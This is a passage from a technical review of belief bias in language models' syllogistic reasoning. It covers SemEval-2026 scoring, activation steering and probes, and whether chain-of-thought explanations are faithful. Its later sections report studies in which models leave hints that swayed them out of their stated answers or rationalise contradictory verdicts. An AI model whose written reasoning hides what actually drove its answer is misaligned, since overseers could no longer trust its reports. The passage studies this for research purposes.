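Valentino and colleagues compare steering settings by dividing accuracy by content effect. This ratio rose by 777% for Llama 3.2 1B and by 468% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 16.48 to 93.65. But Qwen's accuracy rose by only about 1 point, and its content effect fell by less than 5 points.

The ratio exaggerates small changes when its denominator, the content effect, is near zero, and it is undefined at zero. At 90% accuracy, reducing the content effect from 30 to 29 raises the ratio from 3.0 to 3.1, while reducing it from 2 to 1 raises the ratio from 45 to 90. A program that guessed at random and happened to have a content effect of 1 would get a ratio of about 50, five times that of the unsteered Gemma 2 9B, which is 85% accurate. The ratio can also rise when a model gets much worse. With worked examples in the prompt, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy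 from 40.58% to 30.67% but raised its ratio from 2.00 to 2.07. Maraia and colleagues use synthetic data to show the ratio's steep rise near zero and warn that it is hard to interpret, but they keep it as their main measure.

Chance makes this worse. The score averages absolute differences, so random errors never cancel out completely, and a perfectly unbiased model will usually have a content effect above zero. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* derives the expected value for an unbiased model that has accuracy a on each of the four kinds of argument, with N arguments of each kind:

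$$\mathbb{E}[CE] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

The formula predicts that an unbiased model as accurate as the steered Qwen 2.5 7B would have an average content effect of 1.4 with 600 test arguments of each kind. The published value for the steered model is lower, at 0.96. Steering may well have removed most of Qwen's bias, but the difference between a ratio of 65 and one of 94 could be due to chance. The test may also have been smaller than described, since an accuracy of 73.56% is impossible with exactly 2,400 answers and nearly all the published accuracies fit a total of 1,040. With 260 arguments of each kind, the expected content effect rises to 2.1.

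### The ranking at SemEval-2026

The SemEval task on content effects has four subtasks. In the first, systems judge whether English syllogisms are valid. The others add irrelevant premises, more languages, or both. SemEval first announced that it would rank systems by the ratio of accuracy to content effect (CE). The final formula instead divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE). This avoids division by zero when a system has no content effect, and the system's score is then its accuracy.

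Small errors still lower the score a great deal. The English test has 191 syllogisms, about 48 of each kind. One wrong answer lowers accuracy on its kind by about 2 points, and this difference enters two of the four comparisons, so the content effect becomes roughly 1. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a system with 99.48% accuracy scored 57.68, and that correcting a single answer raised the score to 100.

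The formula can also rank a system with more errors above one with fewer. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard on which an entry with four mistakes (97.91% accuracy) scores 95.81 and an entry with one mistake (99.48% accuracy) scores 57.68. The four mistakes were presumably spread evenly over the four kinds of argument, so they left almost no difference in accuracy between the kinds.

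*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* compares the submissions with simulated unbiased systems. Only four entries in the English subtask had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have a content effect of about 2.3 on average, enough to reduce its score to less than half the maximum. Differences between most of the good systems are therefore weak evidence that one is less biased than another.

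The label problem appears here too. *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a program in which language models translate each argument into logic and Z3, an automatic solver, checks whether it is valid. Used alone, the program got about 98% of invalid arguments right but only 52% of valid ones, because most translation mistakes break the link between premises and conclusion. Plausibility changed its accuracy by only 3.4 points on valid arguments and 0.8 on invalid ones, yet its content effect was 26.28. Anyone who saw only that score would think the program had severe belief bias.

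### Steering compared with fine-tuning and provers

The most successful systems in the competition did not use the language model to judge validity. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters for its terms. Ordinary code then identified the mood and figure and looked them up in a table of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar lookup, and both teams were among at least nine that got a perfect score in the English subtask. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* instead combines a small Qwen model, which translates the argument into logic, with an automatic theorem prover.

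Other teams trained the model itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on data with abstract placeholders in place of real-world terms, so that the model would learn to rely on form. The table compares results for the English subtask.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with lookup table (Muhamad and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone (Muhamad and colleagues) | 98.43 | 2.13 | 45.74 |
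| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B (Li and colleagues) | 96.34 | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Qwen3 4B with theorem prover (*UFAL-CUNI*) | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |

Gemini made so few errors on its own that its content effect is about what the formula predicts for an unbiased model, so the lookup table may have mostly corrected a few ordinary mistakes rather than any remaining belief bias. The prover more clearly helped the smaller model, Qwen3 4B. On validation data, accuracy rose from 84.17% when the model answered directly to 95.83% when it only translated the arguments for the prover, and the content effect fell from 14.67 to 2.28.

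Few of these teams tested steering. *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) compared it with prompting and fine-tuning. The best score, 31.16, came from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model with an optimised prompt. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports 27.80 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation, so fine-tuning does not guarantee a high score either.

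The closest comparison between steering and fine-tuning is on Qwen 2.5 7B, which Valentino and colleagues steered and Li and colleagues fine-tuned. Steering brought it to 89.90% and fine-tuning to 96.34%. The two studies used different syllogisms, and the model scored 88.85% on the steering study's set before it was steered, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in tests. Steering takes less compute, since it needs only stored activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But for someone who only wants correct verdicts on syllogisms, a translator and a lookup table work better than any published steering vector.

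A theorem prover ignores content, but the language model that translates arguments into logic may not. In the FregeLogic system, the prover Z3 settled close votes among five language-model classifiers. It overruled a correct majority 11 times, each time by rejecting a valid argument, and 8 of those arguments had unbelievable content. One of them began with "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which the model apparently translated as "no humans are made of glass". The double negative alone may have caused this mistake, but it is hard to rule out that belief contributed.

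## Does steering restore the model's own inference or supply the answer?

K-CAST may have helped the model output a correct answer it had already computed, or the model may have repeated the prediction of the classifier that chose the direction of steering each time. The same question applies to Abstractors, small neural networks that brought six models to about 96–98% accuracy on English syllogisms.

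### How Abstractors work

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* is by the same four researchers as the cross-lingual study by Maraia and colleagues. They aim to make a model process a syllogism about flowers or dolphins as it would the same argument with letters in place of the nouns. An Abstractor takes the model's activation at the last token of the original syllogism and predicts the activation the letter version would produce.

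The researchers trained one Abstractor for each of five or six neighbouring layers, mostly near or just past the middle of the model. The training data came from 2,780 English syllogisms, each paired with its letter version. Every training example is a triplet:

- **The input** is a worded syllogism.
- **The positive target** is a letter syllogism with the same validity that the model judges correctly. This is the input's own letter version if the model gets it right. Otherwise it is the most similar correctly judged one with the same form or, if there is none, with any form.
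- **The negative target** is the most similar correctly judged letter syllogism with the opposite validity.

The Abstractor predicts a direction d̂ and a length m̂, and multiplies them to get the predicted activation â. If a⁺ is the positive target's activation, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the directions of the positive and negative targets, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[1-\cos(\hat d, d^{+})\big] + 0.75\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat d, d^{-})-\mu\big) + \big(\hat m - \lVert a^{+}\rVert\big)^2$$

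The first term is small when the prediction points in the same direction as the positive target. The second penalises a prediction whose similarity to the negative target exceeds a margin μ, and the third penalises a prediction of the wrong length.

To steer, the researchers run the model twice on the same syllogism. The first run provides the activations from which the Abstractors make their predictions. In the second run, the researchers blend each layer's prediction into the activation at every token t of the syllogism:

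$$\tilde a_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,a_t + \alpha_t\,\hat a, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha\,\frac{t-t_{\text{start}}}{T-t_{\text{start}}}$$

The weight α<sub>t</sub> grows from zero at the start of the syllogism to α at the last token. The best values of α were around 0.4 to 0.6. At α = 0.5, after one steered layer, the last token's activation is half original and half predicted. If each blend acts on the result of the previous one, only about 3% (0.5⁵) of the vector that entered the first of five steered layers remains directly after the fifth. The input to the later layers would then come mostly from the Abstractors' predictions and what the model adds along the way.

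### Results in ten languages

The researchers measured success with bias-penalised accuracy (BPA), which lowers a model's accuracy in proportion to its belief bias:

$$\text{BPA} = \text{Acc}\times\big(1-|\text{Acc}_{\text{agree}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{conflict}}|\big)$$

A model that gets 95% of agreeing items and 65% of conflict items right has an accuracy of 80% and a bias gap of 0.30, so its BPA is 56%. Unlike the ratio of accuracy to content effect, BPA doesn't rise sharply as bias approaches zero. A preference for one answer also doesn't count as bias, so a program that always answered "valid" would have no gap and a BPA of 50%.

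The table shows BPA before and after steering. The well-resourced languages are French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese.

| Model | English | Six well-resourced languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 → 95.4 | 42.9 → 86.1 | 55.2 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3 → 97.8 | 57.5 → 86.9 | 54.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 → 98.0 | 43.9 → 89.0 | 47.0 → 73.5 |
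| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 → 97.0 | 63.5 → 90.1 | 58.0 → 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 → 96.1 | 30.0 → 75.4 | 47.6 → 53.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9 → 97.6 | 49.2 → 86.1 | 50.4 → 69.2 |
| Average | 58.1 → 97.0 | 47.8 → 85.6 | 52.0 → 68.4 |

The Abstractors were trained only on English syllogisms, yet they produced gains in all six well-resourced languages. An Abstractor that had only learned to recognise English words such as "all" and "no" would not work in Russian or Chinese, so the models must represent the form of an argument in a similar way across these languages.

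Transfer to Bengali, Swahili and Telugu was much weaker. The unsteered models have a higher average BPA in these three languages than in the well-resourced ones, probably because they can barely process the arguments and answer almost at random, not because they reason better. Random answers give a BPA of about 50%, and Mistral's 53% after steering is hardly better.

The researchers attribute the weaker transfer to noisy representations of languages that were rare in the training data, but results in their appendix suggest another cause. A validity probe trained only on English did badly in these languages, and adding a few training examples in the target language improved it a lot. The activations therefore contained usable information about validity, and part of the problem was that the English-trained probe did not decode it correctly.

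### Capacity and control

The researchers take the results to indicate "that Content Effect reflects a failure of control". They think the models represent logical form well enough, but knowledge about the subject interferes before the models answer. Maraia and colleagues similarly describe their cross-lingual methods as "amplifiers of a latent reasoning ability". Such amplifiers cannot work unless the model already represents validity.

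This is a version of the override account. High accuracy after steering seems to support it, but could also arise if the Abstractors supply the answer. They are trained networks with several layers of their own, so they could learn to classify arguments as valid or invalid and pass the result to the model, which would then only have to output it.

The training procedure encourages this. The positive target always has the correct validity, and the negative target always has the wrong one. When a model misjudges the letter version of an argument, the researchers replace that target with one the model got right. The Abstractor therefore learns to reproduce a corrected version of what the model does with letters. Qwen 2.5 7B misjudges about 28% of valid letter syllogisms, so roughly that share of its valid training examples would have needed a substitute target.

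The researchers also chose to steer the layers where the positive and negative targets differed most. In Qwen3 14B these were layers 24 to 29, which include the layer where Bertolazzi and colleagues added their debiasing vector. The Abstractors thus act in a part of the model where steering can change the verdict.

Another experiment in the appendix used the true label to choose between separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments. Accuracy was about 100% in the well-resourced languages, which shows that a model will give the right answer if the intervention already contains it. The researchers take the result as confirmation that any remaining errors come from the difficulty of telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but making that distinction is the whole task.

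Fine-tuning on the same syllogisms worked about as well as steering. In a comparison on one third of the data, fine-tuning gave a higher English BPA for Qwen 2.5 7B (98.6 against 95.0), a similar one for Gemma 2 9B, and a lower one for Mistral 7B (88.1 against 94.8). The researchers warn that fine-tuning may reinforce superficial shortcuts. An Abstractor trained with the same labels could learn those shortcuts too.

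### Better than the model's own work on letters

If steering only made a model treat words like letters, its accuracy on worded syllogisms should approach its accuracy on letter syllogisms. The researchers call the letter accuracy an upper bound, but all six steered models exceeded it in English, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. The table's last column is their published ratio multiplied by the letter accuracy.

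| Model | Valid letter syllogisms (%) | Invalid letter syllogisms (%) | All letter syllogisms (%) | Worded syllogisms after steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72 | 95 | 83 | 96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81 | 99 | 90 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 83 | 84 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 71 | 85 | 97 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83 | 87 | 85 | 98 |

Some of the models favour one answer when the terms are letters. Mistral accepts every valid argument but also about 29% of the invalid ones, so steering could raise its accuracy just by making it answer "valid" less often. That doesn't explain the improvement in Gemma 2 9B, which is about equally accurate on valid and invalid letter syllogisms and so doesn't strongly favour either answer. Steering still raised its accuracy to about 98%.

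The extra accuracy could come from the Abstractor, which learned from corrected targets. It could also come from the model, if words carry more usable information than letters. The model may track "roses" and "flowers" more easily than X and Y, and plausibility may be the only cause of its errors. The published results don't separate these two explanations, but they rule out the simplest explanation, that steering only gives the model access to the inference it performs on letters.

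### When the answer follows the probe

The cross-lingual study by Maraia and colleagues, published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, makes it easier to see what the added component contributes. Its simplest method moves the activation a towards C<sub>c</sub>, the average for the label that a linear probe predicts:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,(C_c - a)$$

The researchers set α to 1, which makes ã equal to C<sub>c</sub>. This vector replaces the original activation entirely and depends on the argument only through the probe's label, so every argument labeled valid gets the same replacement. Later layers may still read the argument from other token positions.

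| Model | Accuracy before steering (%) | Accuracy of the probe alone (%) | Accuracy after steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.7 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9 | 91.7 | 87.4 |

None of the four steered models was more accurate than its probe in English. Maraia and colleagues also report that all four were 100% accurate on the arguments their probes classified correctly. Together, these figures imply that Qwen and Mistral gave the right answer when the probe was right and almost never when it was wrong, so with this method the model's verdict is the probe's.

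The figures for Gemma and Llama are inconsistent. A model that is right whenever its probe is right must be at least as accurate as the probe, but both models are less accurate than their probes. The numbers may come from different test sets or settings.

The same dependence explains much of the uneven transfer between languages. When the probe was right, average accuracy after steering was still 97% to 100% in the nine other languages. But the English-trained probe was less accurate in those languages, averaging between 81% and 92%. Steering raised Qwen's accuracy from 65% to 91% in Spanish but only from 71% to 73% in Telugu. Mistral's accuracy in Telugu fell from 59% to 50%.

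K-CAST might work the same way, since choosing the steering direction nearly amounts to choosing the answer. Valentino and colleagues don't report how often the neighbours' vote was correct. If it was right about 93% of the time, the vote alone would account for the steered Llama's 92.60% accuracy, but if it was right only 80% of the time, the model must have contributed a good deal.

### What a readable signal proves

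There is a good case that steering does not supply the answer. A probe or an Abstractor takes only the model's activations as input, not the text of the argument. If it can classify new arguments with 97% accuracy, the activations must contain the information needed to do so. The model produced that information, and the added component only reads it.

The cross-lingual results make this reply stronger than it first appears, because they put a limit on how badly the probes can do on arguments that the models get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged 41.1% of the English syllogisms, while its probe misjudged 8.3%. Even if every one of the probe's errors was on an argument that Llama also got wrong, the probe was right on the other 32.8%, which is 80% of Llama's errors. The same calculation gives at least 81% for Mistral, 88% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. (It assumes that the probes and models faced the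 same arguments, and Maraia and colleagues don't make it themselves.)

The override account predicts this, whereas a strong version of the entanglement account predicts that a probe will fail on the arguments the model gets wrong.

However, the model may represent an argument's form without computing whether the conclusion follows. The syllogisms have only 24 logical forms, so an Abstractor or a probe could learn from labelled examples which are valid, and then work much like the lookup table that Fu and colleagues used at SemEval.

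Abstractors are flexible enough that they might supply the answer themselves. For Qwen 2.5 7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, each Abstractor has nearly 9 million parameters and was trained on about 1,850 syllogisms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm to any neural network. In its experiments, such maps matched algorithms almost perfectly even to untrained networks with random weights, and they also worked on new test data. An Abstractor's success on new syllogisms is therefore weak evidence that the model itself performs the inference.

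The probes in the cross-lingual study are linear and can't do much computation of their own, so this objection applies less to them. But with a few thousand dimensions, a linear probe can still learn which of 24 forms are valid if the activations separate the forms clearly.

### Controls that would decide the matter

Four controls would help to show whether the model or the added component does the inference.

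| Control | If the model does the inference | If the added component does it | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the classifier alone | The steered model corrects some of its errors | The steered model is no more accurate | Yes for the cross-lingual study, partly for Abstractors, no for K-CAST |
| Train without validity labels | Bias falls and the model's own errors on letters remain | Most of the gain disappears | No |
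| Hold out whole logical forms | Steering works on the new forms | Steering fails on them | No |
| Remove the heads that perform the inference | Steering stops working | Steering still works | No |

The first control is only partly available for Abstractors because they don't output a verdict. The researchers trained a separate, non-linear probe on the same layers in three of the models, and it classified about 95% of English syllogisms correctly. The steered models were 96% to 98% accurate. This difference is too small to show that the models contributed anything, especially since the probe and the Abstractors had different training procedures and data splits.

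For the second control, researchers could train an Abstractor to predict each syllogism's own letter activation, whether or not the model had judged the letter version correctly, and leave out the negative targets. A simpler test would skip the trained network and insert the real letter activation while the model processes the word version. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on other tasks, checking an added vector against the model's own activations and rescaling it to the size of the natural change. If inserting letter activations made Gemma 2 9B about 84% accurate on words, with the same errors as on letters, the verdicts would at least be the model's own.

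The cross-lingual study comes close to this with networks that learn to map activations on worded syllogisms to activations on letter syllogisms. Maraia and colleagues don't describe removing the letter syllogisms that a model got wrong. In English, the standard version reached 82% in Gemma 2 9B and 89% in Mistral, near those models' accuracies on letters in the Abstractor study. It reached only 51% in Llama, which also did poorly on letters, but 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B, far above Qwen's 83% on letters. The Gemma and Llama results are what we would expect if the method passed on the model's own work on letters, but the Qwen result is not. But the method used separate networks for valid and invalid arguments, and a probe chose between them, so the labels still influenced the results.

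Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a debiasing vector without validity labels and added it to every syllogism, so their result is better evidence that some models have an inference to restore. Their published figures for Qwen3-14B correspond to a rise in BPA from about 68 to 93. Abstractors brought the same model to 97.8 on different syllogisms. If the published accuracy is correct, most of the improvement in this model is possible without an added component that classifies the arguments.

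Holding out logical forms would directly test whether an Abstractor has learned a table. The published experiments split the data at random, with equal proportions of valid and invalid arguments in each part. Each form had more than 100 English examples on average, so almost every form in the test data would also have been in the training data. Researchers would have to hold out logically equivalent forms together, because a classifier could otherwise match a held-out form to an equivalent one in the training data.

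The researchers' tests instead changed the wording or the task. When Maraia and colleagues paraphrased the English syllogisms, accuracy after steering towards the class averages fell by 4 to 9 points but stayed well above the unsteered level. The method therefore probably doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but the paraphrases keep the same logical forms. Abstractors lowered performance on general exam questions, though less on abstract algebra and formal logic than on factual subjects. If they had restored a general ability to reason logically, performance on the logic questions should have improved. But pushing a multiple-choice question's activations towards those of a syllogism could lower performance for unrelated reasons.

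The fourth control requires a circuit for judging validity, which nobody has yet identified in the steered models. Kim and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 Medium completes valid syllogisms rather than judging arguments. With such a circuit, the test would be fairly simple because Abstractors require two runs. Researchers could remove the circuit's heads only in the first run, where the Abstractors read the activations. If steering then failed, the Abstractors would have been relying on the model's own inference. If steering still worked, the Abstractors must have been reaching the verdict from other information, such as the quantifiers and the order of the terms.

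## Do these findings show that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful?

These findings alone don't show that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, because the experiments on circuits, vectors and steering measure verdicts or single words rather than explanations. Belief bias is still a good reason to suspect unfaithfulness, since a model could judge an argument by its plausibility and then defend the verdict on logical grounds. To show that this happens, researchers have to change an argument's plausibility and compare the model's verdicts with its stated reasons. The clearest experiments of this kind use exam questions with misleading hints instead of syllogisms.

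### Two meanings of "faithful"

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, which is what Kim and colleagues' sufficiency test measured.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents the model's internal processes. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the difference between a faithful explanation and a "plausible" one. "Plausible" here means that the explanation is convincing to a reader, regardless of whether a syllogism's conclusion is believable.

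The GPT-2 results concern only the first meaning, because the model outputs a single word, with no explanation to compare with the circuit. Extending the analysis to explanations would be difficult because a model runs once for every token it generates, each time with its own earlier text as input.

### An argument about cows and birds

The appendix to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* contains an example that looks like an unfaithful explanation. The premises are "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion is "no birds are cows". The prompt included instructions to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were realistic.

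The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same form of argument would lead from the true premises that all dogs are mammals and some mammals are not poodles to the false conclusion that no poodles are dogs. The model still called the argument about cows valid, saying that a bird cannot be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". The researchers describe this as reasoning that justifies a believable but unsupported conclusion. They report that the pattern appears consistently on conflict items, but give only this example and no count.

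The model's reason is a fact about the world that the premises don't contain. If we add it to the premises, the conclusion does follow, since all cows are mammals and no birds are. The model may therefore have judged this stronger argument, or it may have misread "some mammals are not birds" as "no mammals are birds". In either case, its explanation would accurately describe a wrong computation. But the model could equally have settled on "valid" because the conclusion is true, and then produced a reason to fit. We can't tell from the transcript which of these happened.

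*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two stages at which beliefs can enter:

$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q)\; P(A \mid Q, R)$$

Belief may affect the step from the question (Q) to the written reasoning (R), or the step from R to the answer (A). If it affects only the first step, the model writes biased reasons and answers in line with them. If it affects the second, the model can write a sound argument and then give an answer that contradicts it.

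Rationalisation is harder to detect. A model that has already reached the verdict "valid" will tend to write reasons that support it, so agreement between its reasons and its answer does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

A reader can still reject the explanation about birds without knowing whether it is faithful, because it relies on something that isn't in the premises. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will judge other arguments.

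### How much does chain of thought reduce the bias?

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares direct answers with chain of thought using bias-penalised accuracy (BPA). The table shows the change for the three models the researchers say they used in this comparison.

| Model | English | Six well-resourced languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
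|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 → 81.7 | 42.9 → 57.7 | 55.2 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 → 69.9 | 43.9 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 → 34.3 | 30.0 → 34.2 | 47.6 → 50.0 |

Chain of thought helped Qwen a great deal in English but hardly helped Mistral. If Mistral was at least 50% accurate, a BPA of 34.3 means that its accuracy on agreeing and conflict items still differed by 31 points or more. The chain-of-thought scores come from a third of the data and the others from all of it, so small differences mean little. The researchers also asked for only a few sentences of reasoning, and longer reasoning might have helped more. (They publish English scores for three more models, which gained 7 to 12 points, although their description of the method mentions only the three in the table.)

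Bertolazzi and colleagues found larger improvements. Across their ten models, the bias score ranged from 6 to 42 points without chain of thought and from −1 to 15 points with it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which appears in both studies, the published accuracy and bias score correspond to a rise in BPA from about 44 to 76 with chain of thought. The syllogisms and prompts differed, but both studies indicate that chain of thought removed much, but not all, of this model's bias.

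A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't guarantee that the model writes any reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues excluded two of their three prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B from one analysis because the model mostly answered directly. Poddar and colleagues told models to think step by step but also to respond with exactly one word, so the result has little bearing on written explanations.

When models did write out their reasoning, many verdicts changed. This is evidence that the text is not always added after the model has already reached its verdict. But the benefit may come from the extra computation the model gets by writing more tokens before it answers, rather than from the content of the reasoning.

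### How to test explanations of syllogisms

The arguments about cows and poodles suggest a direct test. They have the same invalid form and true premises, but one has a plausible conclusion and the other doesn't. Suppose a model calls the first valid and the second invalid. Form cannot explain the difference, so the model's verdict must depend on the words. Researchers could then check whether the model's reasons reveal this, and calculate

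$$U = \frac{\text{changed verdicts whose reasons omit the influence of plausibility}}{\text{all changed verdicts}}$$

Researchers would need to run each argument several times, since some verdicts change by chance. They would also need to use several sets of terms, since changing the words can affect more than a conclusion's plausibility. Finally, they would have to decide what counts as disclosure. The model that wrote "a bird is not a mammal" revealed that it was using world knowledge, but it didn't state that this broke the task's rules.

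Bertolazzi and colleagues already have suitable syllogisms, but they compare only the models' verdicts and don't report checking the reasons the models give, including in their cross-steering experiments with chain of thought.

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour, which avoids having to decide whether it mentions the right cause. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a second model to read an explanation and predict what the first model would answer if the input were different. In one example, a user's opinion changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no", but the model's reasoning didn't mention the opinion. After the model was trained to make its behaviour easier to predict, its reasoning contained an argument for "yes" followed by a statement that it was deferring to the user.

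Applied to syllogisms, this test might give the explanation about cows a good score. A reader who sees that the model relied on a fact about birds could predict that it would reject the argument about poodles, where no such fact is available. If the explanation had claimed that the conclusion followed from the form alone, the reader would have made the wrong prediction. This is a reason to treat the published example as a logical error, and as evidence of unfaithfulness only if further tests support that.

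### Experiments with hints

Hints make it easier to identify a cause the model should have mentioned. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether a model that gives the suggested answer mentions the hint. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarises an earlier study which found that reasoning models mentioned the hints that influenced them less than half the time.

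*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 12 open reasoning models, which write "thinking" text before the answer that a user normally reads. The models answered exam questions from two sets, MMLU and GPQA. In 10,506 cases, a model chose a wrong answer that a hint had suggested. In 11.8% of these cases, or about 1,240, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

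Where models acknowledged a hint depended on its type. They acknowledged appeals to a professor's authority in both their thinking and their answer in 58.8% of cases, but usually acknowledged the hints that Young classifies as "consistency" and "unethical" only in their thinking (72.2% and 62.7%). Models also differed widely in how often their thinking and answer diverged, with a rate of 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

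*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even larger gap for some models. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers. These figures come from matching keywords, so the paper treats them as only a rough indication. A keyword search could also count a hint as acknowledged when the model mentions it only to dismiss it.

These results are better evidence of unfaithful explanations than anything from the syllogism studies, but the exact rates are uncertain. Some models might have chosen the suggested wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report. A short answer that leaves out the hint may also be an incomplete summary of the thinking rather than a false one.

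*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Some chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers drew more samples from the same model, at least one was much more likely to mention a professor's hint, though not hints conveyed by black squares or metadata. They take this as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time but the model mentions it only sometimes. They may be right, but someone who reads a single explanation still cannot tell whether it leaves out a hint.

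The argument is weaker for belief bias. An explanation of an exam answer can omit a hint and still contain only true statements. But if a model claims that a conclusion follows from the premises alone when the conclusion's plausibility decided the answer, the explanation is wrong about what the model was asked to judge.

Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote coherent arguments for each answer. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues present preliminary evidence that a preference for "yes" or "no" causes the contradictions.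 A preference for "valid" or "invalid" could have the same effect on syllogisms, so a study of models' explanations would have to separate this preference from the influence of plausibility.

### Which written steps affect the answer?

Other methods test whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and chose ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

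Their main method is resampling. For each sentence S, they let the model finish its solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence T, and the researchers keep only the cases where T differs in meaning from S. The importance of S is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

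D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose, for example, that a model answers "valid" 90% of the time with a certain sentence and 50% of the time with a different one. The importance is then about 0.51, but it would be zero if the model answered "valid" 90% of the time in both cases.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not have shown that the sentence mattered, because the model still had to do the conversion.

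Bogdan and colleagues also identified "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and found that removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so resampling is probably the safer method.

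Resampling could help to explain the verdict on cows and birds. If replacing "a bird is not a mammal" usually changed the verdict to "invalid", the model must have relied on that fact. If the model called the argument valid whatever it wrote instead, it might have settled on the verdict beforehand, or it might have reached the same verdict in another way. A small effect from replacing one sentence therefore doesn't prove that the whole explanation is a rationalisation. A large effect doesn't prove that the explanation is complete either, because the plausibility of the conclusion may have led the model to write that sentence.

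*RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model follows its reasoning by inserting a flawed version of it. A response counts as faithful if the model follows the flawed reasoning to a wrong answer or openly corrects it. It counts as unfaithful if the answer departs from the reasoning without acknowledgement, which the paper calls a "silent correction". By this standard, a response can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not its answer is right, so accuracy on syllogisms cannot measure how faithful a model's explanations are.

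### Models trained to reason at length

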